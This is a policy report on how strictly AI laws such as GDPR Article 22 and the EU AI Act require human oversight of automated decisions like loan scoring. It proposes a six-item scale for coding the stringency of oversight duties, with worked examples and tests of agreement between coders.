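# How strictly AI laws require human oversight, 2024 to 2026

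## What is a human oversight mandate?

A human oversight mandate is a legal requirement that a person supervise, be able to intervene in, review or make a decision involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Legislators have put these mandates into general AI statutes, data-protection rules and laws on single fields such as health insurance. Most concern decisions with serious consequences for someone, such as whether they get a loan, a job, a school place or a welfare payment. Mandates differ in whether they bind the company that builds the system or the organisation that uses it, and in whether the person steps in before the decision affects the applicant or only after the applicant complains.

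Suppose a woman applies online to a bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank uses a system bought from a software company to turn her income, debts and payment history into a score, and it refuses anyone who falls below a cut-off. Without a person involved, the system can score her, apply the cut-off and send a refusal within seconds. A law can place a person at three points in that sequence.

### Before, during or after the decision

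Under prior approval, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. A credit officer receives the score, reads the file and decides before the bank writes to the applicant. A person reviews every application, including the easy ones.

In supervision during operation, the system issues its own decisions while a person watches and can intervene or stop it. The officer may never open this applicant's file, but sees approval rates, alerts and perhaps a sample of decisions. If refusals in one postcode double overnight, the officer can reverse them or switch the system off. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) describes these powers as overriding, suspending or disregarding an output.

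With review on request, a person looks at the refusal only after it has gone out, and only if the applicant asks. This depends on her knowing there is something to ask about, but people do not always realise that an automated system has decided their case, as the EDPS pointed out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Even a successful review may come too late for her to use the money as she had planned.

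Several laws combine these designs. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That reasoning most strongly supports prior approval. It supports supervision only to the extent that the supervisor notices problems in time, and it barely supports review on request. The EDPS also counts testing before launch as oversight, but those tests don't check the decision about any particular applicant.

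### Who carries the duty, and for which systems

A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents, takes both definitions from the EU's AI Act. Some American laws use the term "developer" instead of "provider". In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own scoring system can be both.

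The split matters because the provider and the bank control different parts of oversight. The provider can build in a stop button and a screen that shows which facts lowered the score, but only the bank can hire the credit officer, train her and give her enough time per file. A duty that falls on the provider alone therefore makes oversight possible but does not guarantee it.

General AI laws seldom require human oversight of every system. They place their heavier duties on a class of systems, defined mostly by area of use, that the EU calls "high-risk" and South Korea calls "high-impact". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* of the EU, South Korean and Japanese laws, the EU list covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, and the Act adds certain systems used as safety components of products. The South Korean list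 expressly includes hiring and loan screening. Japan's law has no such classes. A system that screens the loan applicant would therefore face the heavier duties in the EU and South Korea, while a spam filter would not.

### When a person takes a system out of the law

Some laws also contain a human-involvement threshold, which exempts a system or places it in a less strictly regulated class if a person takes a real part in the decision. Readers can easily mistake this threshold for a duty to involve a person.

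One country might require a credit officer to approve every refusal of credit, so a bank there would break the law if it let an automated system refuse applicants on its own. Another country might regulate only decisions that a machine makes alone. A bank there could choose either to let the system decide and give applicants notice and a right of review, or to involve an officer in the decisions, which would free it from those obligations.

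The threshold gives the bank an incentive to use the cheapest officer who meets it, so the rule's effect depends on how much involvement counts. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation document on the EU's data-protection rules published in March 2025, equates a "solely" automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. On that test, decisions are still solely automated when a clerk clicks "confirm" two hundred times an hour.

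Real cases are less clear. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on whether a suspect went into custody or onto a rehabilitation programme, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS cites HART as a support tool that risked becoming the decision-maker in practice. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This is design advice, and the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation. Still, it shows why the wording of a threshold deserves as much attention as the wording of a duty. A demanding threshold widens a law's reach because fewer firms can claim that a person really took part. But a law with a threshold and no duty to involve a person can still allow every loan decision to be fully automated.

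### Article 22 of the GDPR

Much of this is modeled on a law older than the AI laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (*Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, GDPR.eu). The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

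Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply if a credit officer takes a meaningful part. If nobody does, the bank can use the automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or she has given explicit consent. When the bank relies on contract or consent, it must also let her obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision, which amounts to review on request. When a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

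Article 22 thus contains both a threshold and a duty, and lawyers long disagreed about whether it is a prohibition or a right that individuals must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is a prohibition, a bank that automates refusals without a valid exception breaks the law even when no customer complains. If it is a right, the bank can automate refusals until a customer invokes it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes a right but adds that such processing is lawful only under the exceptions, which comes close to a prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. It also held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision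 when the lender draws strongly on it. After that ruling, a bank can hardly avoid Article 22 by having a clerk simply approve the score it receives.

Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, puts no duty on the company that built the system, and does not require anyone to monitor the system while it runs. The newer AI laws address some of these gaps and borrow the older vocabulary. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning for the AI Act could take cues from the GDPR's demand for "meaningful" involvement.

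The article may change because the European Commission proposed amending the EU's digital laws in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour and a critic of the package, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The member states resisted at least part of this. A compromise text from April 2026, explained in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with its limited exceptions. It loosened one point by letting a bank rely on the contract exception even where a human officer could have made the same decision. The member states agreed their position on the data part of the package on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training,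 weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Reasons for and against

Legislators who want a person in the process have four main concerns: error, accountability, dignity and control. A scoring system can misclassify people or carry over bias from its data, and it may mishandle an unusual case, such as an applicant whose tax records conflict with the income she declared. A credit officer can telephone her to ask why. Somebody should also be able to answer for a refusal, although the EDPS warns that organisations can use the human to deflect blame from the system. The concern about dignity is that nobody should become "the mere object of a machine decision", as the lawyer Thomas Helbing writes in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. This concern would remain even if a scoring system were more accurate than any credit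 officer, whereas the argument from error gets weaker as systems improve. Control means being able to stop a system that has begun to do harm.

Firms' first objection is cost, which depends heavily on the mandate's design. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and an officer needs 15 minutes to review each one (the figures are invented). Prior approval of every application would take 2,500 hours a month, the work of about sixteen people. If the system refuses 3,000 applicants and one in fifty of them asks for a review, review on request would take 15 hours. Prior approval also causes delay, since an applicant who could have had an answer in seconds has to wait for an officer to reach her file.

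Firms may also lose some of the benefits they bought the system for. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors, whom the EDPS quotes, describe badly designed combinations of humans and machines in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed" and human bias undoes the machine's consistency. Kyrychenko and colleagues go further and see a paradox in legally requiring human control over systems meant to act autonomously. The paradox is real when a person must approve the system's actions in advance, but it applies much less to supervision or review on request, which let the system act while a person remains available to step in.

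Another doubt, shared by people who favour oversight, is that the person may not catch the errors. The economist Johannes Walter told Andrews that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The EDPS also says that oversight is not a complete solution, and that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly.

### The laws and their status

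A law can be in force for years before a particular duty in it applies, as with the EU's AI Act. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it entered into force that August. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products.

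The table gives the main instruments. Several US states also have narrower statutes on single fields, with dates and status of their own.

| Law | Date adopted | Status on 6 December 2026 | Kind of instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | 13 June 2024 | In force; high-risk rules apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | EU regulation |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 26 December 2024 | In force since 22 January 2026 | National statute |
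| Japan: AI Promotion Act | 28 May 2025 | In force | National statute |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI services | 10 July 2023 | In force since 15 August 2023 | Administrative rules |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Not enacted; the Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 | Bill | Proposed national statute |
| Colorado: law on automated decisions | 17 May 2024 (first version); since rewritten | Enacted | State statute |
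| California: ADMT (automated decision-making technology) regulations | September 2025 (final approval) | In force; ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027 | Agency regulations under a state privacy statute |

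## How can the strictness of an oversight duty be coded?

The seven instruments listed above differ in legal form, in whom they bind and in when they apply, so reading them side by side does not show which is the strictest. Researchers who compare environmental rules, gun laws or treaties have the same problem, and they usually handle it by coding. They fix a list of questions and permitted answers in advance, use the legal text to answer each question, and record the answer as a number or a category. If the questions and answers are well defined, a second person coding the same text will record the same answers.

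### Counting rules and grading them

Counting pages or words is the easiest method. Some researchers have measured regulation by the number of pages in the US Federal Register, where federal agencies publish their rules, and the RegData project counts words such as "shall" and "must". Radaelli and Rangoni (2025), in *Regulation and its Metrics*, object that even one page can impose a very strict prohibition. Similarly, an oversight rule such as "A physician must approve every denial" contains a single "must", yet it may cost an insurer far more than ten paragraphs about record-keeping.

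Policy researchers therefore separate the amount of regulation from its severity. Knill, Schulze and Tosun (2011), in *Measuring environmental policy change*, call the number of policies and instruments in a field its "density". They use "intensity" for how strict those instruments are and how many firms or activities they cover. They studied clean air rules in 24 OECD countries from 1976 to 2003, using a list of twenty things a government might regulate, such as the lead content of petrol, and twelve kinds of instrument, from taxes to bans. They counted each new rule, tighter limit or wider scope as one expansion, and each repeal or loosening as one dismantling. The score was the number of expansions minus the number of dismantlings.

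The method does not measure the size of each change, because its developers saw no good way to compare a tax rate with an emission limit. A drastic cut in permitted emissions therefore counts the same as a slight one. Applied to oversight, the method would count a new right to ask for human review and a new ban on automated refusals as one change each. A researcher could learn that a country's rules had changed, and in which direction, but not how strict either clause was.

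*Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) weights each climate policy instrument by six features: objectives, scope, integration into a wider package, budget, implementation and monitoring. *Assessing climate ambition through policy outputs* (Ye, 2025) similarly combines the depth of policies with their breadth, for 35 large emitters. It makes sense to grade each oversight duty before adding up the scores too, but the features have to change. Budget matters for a subsidy because the government funds it, whereas a bank pays its own credit officer to carry out oversight. Grading an oversight duty also requires checking whether the person in charge can reverse a decision, which isn't relevant to a carbon tax.

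The OECD's index of environmental policy has the most developed scoring method of the group. Botta and Koźluk (2014) built the first version, which they described as a simplification, in *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*. The update, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD countries* (2022), covers 13 instruments in 40 countries from 1990 to 2020. The instruments have different units, such as dollars per tonne for a carbon tax and milligrams per cubic metre for a limit on nitrogen oxides, so the OECD converts them all to scores from 0 to 6. For each instrument, it ranks the observations from every country and year. Having no policy scores 0, and anything above the 90th percentile of existing policies scores 6. Five equal steps between the 10th and 90th percentiles set the other thresholds. For green electricity quotas, the 10th percentile is 2% and the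 90th is 17%, so each step is three percentage points. The OECD then groups the instruments into three equally weighted sub-indices, one for market-based rules such as taxes, one for limits and standards, and one for technology support.

This method ranks quantities, and an oversight duty seldom has one. The OECD dropped deposit-and-refund schemes from the update partly because the data recorded only whether a country had one, and most of an oversight clause's features are also recorded as yes or no. Percentile scores also depend on other countries' rules. If many countries tightened theirs, a recalculated index would give an unchanged clause a lower score, and with few oversight duties to rank, one new statute could shift all the other scores. The index also doesn't account for exemptions from the taxes and trading schemes it covers. That would be a serious omission in oversight law, where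 a human-involvement threshold can exempt many firms.

All these researchers score what governments enact and leave the results for separate study. Knill and colleagues had tested whether the strictness of air rules could instead be inferred from pollution data. Some of their models linked stricter rules to lower emissions, but they found no consistent relationship across pollutants and model specifications. A score for an oversight clause likewise measures only how much the text requires. Only tests of oversight in practice can establish whether reviewers catch more errors as a result.

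### Taking a rule apart

Before grading a duty, a coder has to decide where it begins and ends and who owes it. In 1995, the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised a tool for this, called a grammar of institutions. As Radaelli and Rangoni explain, the grammar splits a statement into five parts: the actor it applies to, the verb that obliges, permits or forbids, the action or outcome it aims at, the conditions, and the consequence of disobeying.

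Suppose a law says that a bank must have a credit officer approve every automated loan refusal before sending it, or pay a fine. The actor is the bank, the verb is "must", and the aim is the officer's approval. The conditions are that an automated system proposed the refusal and that the bank has not yet sent it. The consequence is the fine. Crawford and Ostrom call a statement a "rule" only if it has all five parts. They would call this one a norm if it had no fine, and a strategy if it also had no "must".

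Coding a vague clause this way quickly shows what it leaves out. "High-risk AI systems shall be subject to human oversight" has a verb and an aim but no actor, so a reader cannot tell whether the provider or the deployer has to act. But the grammar was designed to describe rules, not to grade their strictness. A coder would record a fine in the same slot whether it was €500 or 3% of worldwide turnover. The grammar also has no separate slot for the reviewer's training, although Ostrom's wider framework has a category, "boundary rules", for who may occupy a position.

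In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and other scholars of international law proposed grading how "legalised" an arrangement is on three dimensions, which Radaelli and Rangoni also describe: obligation (how far it binds the parties), precision (how little room it leaves for interpretation) and delegation (how much authority it gives to a third party such as a court). Obligation ranges from texts that expressly disclaim any legal force to unconditional duties, with duties that have escape clauses and duties merely to "endeavour" to do something in between. Those middle grades are useful for oversight law, where a firm may have to provide human review only "where technically feasible".

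Researchers using this approach have rated the same institutions, including the International Court of Justice, as more or less legalised depending on how they defined the three dimensions and which one they weighted most. Bélanger and Fontaine-Skronski later proposed treating obligation as a necessary condition, so that no amount of precision or delegation could make up for its absence.

### Scales made for AI policy

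Work on AI law began by recording what the laws cover. *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid to record which of five components of AI (people and organisations, algorithms, data, computing power and energy) a jurisdiction regulates, and with which of three tools (registration and disclosure, monitoring, and enforcement). The paper fills in the grid for the EU, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States as of June 2024. The grid shows that the EU regulates algorithms but not the energy AI uses. Two jurisdictions with the same cell filled in may still differ greatly in how much they demand, and no cell covers a person's part in a decision.

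*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, August 2026) sets out 25 criteria in five categories and divides each criterion into narrower questions, which an evaluator scores from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified). Four of the questions concern human oversight: whether the country requires a person in the loop for critical decisions, whether it defines meaningful human control, whether it deals with increasingly autonomous systems, and whether operators can override a system or shut it down. On the first, encouraging a person in the loop scores 2, requiring one for some critical decisions scores 3, and requiring one for all critical decisions in high-risk uses scores 5.

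The framework was designed to assess whole countries, which limits its use for comparing oversight duties. An evaluator scores a national portfolio of laws, strategies and guidance, so a strong duty on deployers and a weak one on providers merge into one judgment. By default, oversight makes up only 4% of a country's score, because each category counts for 20% and oversight is one of five criteria in its category. The oversight questions have no grade for review on request and do not cover the reviewer's competence. State laws count only if the evaluator declares a wider scope beforehand. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied the scheme to complete portfolios, so nobody knows how well two evaluators would agree.

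Legal force should be scored separately from detail, because a single score for strictness would hide differences in force. The EU and South Korean AI Acts would each score 5 for legal force, while Singapore's guidance, which is detailed but voluntary, would score 2.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) code each provision by who carries the obligation, whether the wording is "must", "should" or "may", and whether the instrument is binding law, soft law, a strategy or a proposal. Their jurisdictions include the EU, South Korea, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or China. They found 382 provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents, of which only 22% were in binding law. They concluded that the jurisdictions agree on the form of their rules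 but differ in the force behind them. The study does not cover human oversight of decisions, so a coder of oversight duties can use its method but not its results.

Schwab and colleagues also recorded 205 confirmed absences, where they completed a defined search and found nothing. If they could not complete a search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. Prabhakar and colleagues similarly have evaluators mark a question "not scorable" when the documents do not allow an answer. Without such rules, a country whose regulations are hard to find or translate would look laxer than it is.

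### A six-item scale for a single duty

None of these schemes grades an individual oversight duty, so this report uses a new scale, set out below, which nobody has yet tested on other laws. It scores each duty separately. A statute that requires the provider to build in a stop button and the deployer to assign trained staff gets two scores. The report does not add these into a country score, because splitting one duty into two clauses would then raise the total.

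A coder gives each duty 0 to 3 points on six items, and 0 always means that the feature is absent.

| Item | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Binding, with a qualifier or an alternative | Binding outright |
| Scope | One sector | Several areas, but only public or only private bodies | Several areas, public and private bodies |
| Timing | Review on request | Supervision during operation | Prior approval |
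| Power | The person can look | The person can reverse a decision | The person can also stop the system |
| Capability | A named person | Competence required | Competence plus authority and support |
| Enforcement | Orders only, or fines only for defying an order | Fixed-sum fines | Turnover-based fines or private lawsuits |

The code for force is based on the middle grades of legalisation. A qualifier is a phrase such as "where technically feasible", and an alternative lets the organisation do something other than provide oversight, such as offer an opt-out from the automated system. The code for scope comes from the work on policy intensity. The code for enforcement is based on the grammar's last slot, with the addition of the grades that the slot lacks.

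Timing is ranked by how much can go wrong before a person steps in, so prior approval is the strictest requirement and review on request is the least strict. Stringency here means how much a provision demands, not whether it is wise. Prior approval would be a poor rule for a bank that blocks suspicious card payments within a second, and a good supervisor with a stop button would serve its customers better. The rule still counts as strict because it makes such fast automation impossible.

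Power and capability concern the person who does the oversight. A duty gets one point for power if that person can see the system's score but cannot change the outcome. Capability is lowest when the law only requires the organisation to designate someone. It is higher if that person must be competent, and higher still if she must also have the authority and support to do the job, since a trained reviewer with two minutes per file and a manager who resents reversals will reverse few decisions.

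The order of the enforcement grades depends on whom the law is meant to deter. A maximum fine of €100,000 is the same for a bank with €50 million in annual turnover as for one with €50 billion, while a fine of 1% of turnover would be €500,000 for the first and €500 million for the second. Private lawsuits share the top grade because an injured person can go to court without waiting for an authority to act. Someone who thinks few applicants would sue might rank lawsuits lower.

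The scale has no item for precision, so "appropriate human oversight" and a page of detailed procedure can get the same points if both reach the same levels. To reduce this problem, the coder follows a rule taken from Prabhakar and colleagues and gives the highest level whose whole description the text supports. A vague clause therefore gets no credit for powers it doesn't mention. Penalties are often in a separate chapter of a law, and the coder counts them if they cover the duty.

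The coder records whether a law has a human-involvement threshold as a separate yes or no. Scoring the threshold with points would be misleading, because it is not a duty and can narrow or widen the law's reach, depending on how much involvement it requires.

### Two invented clauses

Clause A is an invented example: "No health insurer may deny a claim on the basis of an automated system's output until a licensed physician has examined the claim and approved the denial. The regulator may fine an insurer up to $10,000 for each breach." The clause is fully binding but covers only one sector. It requires prior approval by a person who can overturn the decision but cannot stop the system. The physician's licence is evidence of competence, but the clause provides no support or protected authority. The fine is capped at a fixed sum.

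Clause B is broader and milder. It reads, "Where practicable, a company or public body that uses an automated system to decide on credit, employment, housing or education must let the person affected request a review by a trained member of staff, who may change the decision. The regulator may fine the organisation up to $10,000 for each breach." It loses a point for force because the duty applies only "where practicable". It gets full marks for scope and only one point for timing.

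| | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 3 |
| Timing | 3 | 1 |
| Power | 2 | 2 |
| Capability | 2 | 2 |
| Enforcement | 2 | 2 |
| **Sum (maximum 18)** | **13** | **12** |
| Sum with scope counted twice (maximum 21) | 14 | 15 |
| Geometric mean | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Lowest item | 1 | 1 |

The text score is the unadjusted sum of the six items, and by that measure Clause A is stricter by one point. It changes only if the wording or legal form changes. The applied score adjusts the text score for a particular date. It is 0 if the duty does not yet apply. If the duty applies but penalties are suspended, the coder sets enforcement to 0 and keeps the scores for the other five items.

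Suppose a legislature adopts Clause A in 2025, the duty applies from July 2026, and the regulator can impose fines only from July 2027. The text score is 13 throughout. The applied score is 0 in May 2026, 11 in December 2026 and 13 from July 2027. Legislators sometimes postpone duties after adopting them, as the EU did with its high-risk rules, and the text score alone would not show the change.

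A duty that starts next month and a bill that may never pass both get an applied score of 0, although firms will already be preparing for the duty. The codebook of Schwab and colleagues separates such cases with labels such as "adopted, not yet in force" and "proposed", and an applied score needs a similar note beside it. A high applied score does not prove that anyone enforces the duty. Some researchers who study policy intensity count an agency's staff, money and procedures as part of a rule's strictness. The six-item scale leaves them out because they belong to the agency and may change while the law stays the same.

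### What the weights decide

Clause A's lead depends on giving every item the same weight. The clauses differ on only three items: A is one point ahead on force and two ahead on timing, and B is two ahead on scope. If scope counts twice, A rises by one point to 14 and B by three to 15, so B leads. With the other weights at 1, the clauses tie at 13.5 points when scope has a weight of 1.5, and B leads at any higher weight. If timing counts twice instead, A wins by 16 to 13.

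The right weights depend on what one wants oversight to achieve, so legal reading cannot settle them. A patients' group might care most that a doctor sees each denial before it takes effect, while an equality body might prefer a modest right that also covers job applicants, tenants and students. Equal weights are also a convention, but they make it harder to pick weights that favour a preferred country. Prabhakar and colleagues would allow other weights only if the evaluator declares and justifies them before scoring and also reports the equal-weight result.

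If one duty scores at least as high as another on all six items and higher on at least one, it ranks as stricter under any positive weights. If Clause B covered only private companies in one sector, for example, it would score 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, and Clause A would rank as stricter whatever the weights. As written, Clause A requires more but covers fewer organisations, so the ranking depends on the weights.

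### Adding, multiplying or taking the lowest item

When item scores are added, points on one item make up for missing points on another. A duty could get the top score for force, scope, timing and enforcement but zero for power and capability. To avoid a huge fine, firms in every sector would need a person to look at every decision before it takes effect, but that person would not have to understand the decision or be able to change it. This duty would total 12 points, the same as a duty with 2 on every item, which most people would consider more serious.

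The geometric mean deals with this by multiplying the six scores and taking the sixth root. For Clause A, the product is 72 and the sixth root is about 2.04. For Clause B, they are 48 and about 1.91. Uneven scores lower the result, so the duty with 2 on every item gets 2.00, slightly more than Clause B, although both sum to 12. The duty with two empty items gets 0.

That zero is also the method's weakness, because legislators often say nothing about the reviewer's training, and a strict prior-approval rule with one such gap would score 0, the same as no law at all. Clause A's applied score would also fall from 2.04 to 0 for the year in which fines are suspended, even though an insurer that skipped the doctor would still be breaking the law. Adding 1 to every score before multiplying would avoid the zeros, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary and affects how much a gap counts.

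Taking the lowest item score assumes that one weak item weakens the whole duty. This is reasonable for some items, since a reviewer without power achieves little however large the fine, but it does not hold for all of them. Clause A scores lowest on scope, yet its narrow scope does not weaken the protection of a patient whose claim it covers. Clause B scores lowest on timing. Both clauses get 1, so the method cannot separate them. It would produce many such ties among real laws because it ignores five of the six scores.

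One compromise is to make one or two items necessary conditions, as Bélanger and Fontaine-Skronski proposed for obligation. A coder could say that a duty without any power to change or stop anything is not an oversight duty in the full sense, and then add up the remaining items. The text score uses plain addition instead, because anyone can check it by eye and because a gap lowers the total without reducing it to zero. But addition assumes that the steps are equal, so that moving from review on request to supervision counts as much as moving from a fixed fine to one based on turnover. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that the numbers on their own scale give an order but do not prove equal distances, and this is also true here. Any report of the sum should therefore include the six separate scores and a check on whether another method would change the order.

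### Would another coder agree?

Several of the scores above are open to argument. One lawyer might see "where practicable" as an escape clause, and another as a phrase that courts will read narrowly. A third might think that a physician's licence brings professional independence and give Clause A three points for capability. The usual safeguard is double coding, in which two people score the same texts independently. Prabhakar and colleagues add that the coders should calculate their agreement before discussing any differences, and keep the original scores on record after settling on a final one.

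The simplest measure is the share of identical scores, but it flatters the coders. If nine duties in ten were binding outright, two people who gave 3 for force without reading anything would agree perfectly. It also treats a near miss and a complete misunderstanding alike. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for both:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

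An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative value means the coders disagree more than they would by chance, perhaps because one of them reversed the scale.

Suppose two coders score the timing of five clauses. The first gives 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1, and the second gives 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. They differ only on the fourth clause, by one point, so the squared differences add up to 1. Dividing by the five clauses gives an observed disagreement of 0.2. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between all possible pairs of the ten scores, which is 1.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1.53, or 0.87.

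If the second coder instead gives the fourth clause a 1, confusing prior approval with review on request, the coders still agree on four of the five clauses, but the observed disagreement rises to 0.8, the expected disagreement rises to 1.69, and alpha falls to 0.53. Squared differences assume equal steps between the levels. The ordinal form of alpha doesn't, and it measures the gap between two levels by how many of the recorded scores lie between them, which suits the six-item scale better. Ordinal alpha is 0.89 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

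Krippendorff advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest weighted kappa for two coders using an ordered scale, and alpha for larger teams. Weighted kappa is an older statistic that, like alpha, counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Alpha also works with two coders, and it can be calculated when some scores are missing, which helps when only one coder can read a law in the original Korean or Portuguese.

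Agreement between coders should be calculated separately for each item, because an acceptable average can hide one definition that coders interpret differently. Low agreement on an item usually means that its definition needs rewriting, but it can also mean that the laws hardly differ on that item. If nearly every duty scores 3 for force, the expected disagreement is tiny, so one different score can sharply lower alpha. Only one person has coded with the six-item scale so far. Until others have scored the same duties, a gap of a point or two between two laws is too small to show which is stricter.

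## What does the EU AI Act require, and from when?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to oversee it. Both duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system that goes on sale before the relevant date may never have to comply.

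### Which systems are high-risk

*Article 6* of the EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is AI intended for particular uses that Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

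A system used in one of these areas is high-risk only if its specific use is on the list. The list includes scoring the creditworthiness of individuals but not scoring companies from their balance sheets, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain.

A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. The Commission warns in the general part of the draft that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and sales material promote them. A deployer can also become a provider. For example, if a bank scores loan applicants with a general chatbot whose maker has clearly excluded lending, the bank changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, it then takes on the provider's duties, including the design duty in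 Article 14.

Adding a person to the process can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change how the AI Act classifies the system. According to the Commission, a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose. The bank's scoring system is high-risk whether it refuses applicants itself or advises an officer who does.

### When a system only assists a person

Article 6(3) contains a narrower exemption. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions. The examples here come from the Commission's draft guidelines.

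| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking files, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving a finished piece of human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for a person to review | Proposing outcomes on live cases |
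| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer needs | Recommending how to decide the individual case |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or performance at work. Credit scoring is profiling, so the bank's supplier cannot use the exemption, and neither can a firm whose software predicts how well job applicants will perform.

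Only the condition on past decisions mentions human review, which must be "proper". The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review of the system's result together with the material behind the original decision. A clerk who accepted every discrepancy the system flagged would not meet this standard. Providers also cannot split a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system, including a chain of AI agents.

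Article 6(3) therefore sets a demanding threshold for human involvement, since a person's presence is never enough by itself to exempt a system. Its weak point is that the provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and no authority has to approve the exemption first. The provider must document its assessment before selling the system, enter the system in an EU database and show the assessment to any national authority that asks. But a provider that interprets the conditions generously can sell a system without oversight features until someone checks. The Commission wants a narrow interpretation, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the conditions mean.

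### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse might include a bank applying a score designed for small loans to mortgage applicants.

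The provider then chooses oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. It can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the scoring system, the provider might build in an alert for sudden rises in refusals, or instruct the bank to recheck fifty refusals a week.

Through these measures the provider must enable the overseer to do five things:

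- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

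The provider must supply all the abilities on this list only "as appropriate and proportionate". In the loan example, the provider would probably have to show the officer which facts lowered a score, let her approve an applicant below the cut-off and let her switch off automatic refusals. It cannot ensure that she stays aware of automation bias, but it can warn her or design the screen so that she records her own view before she sees the score.

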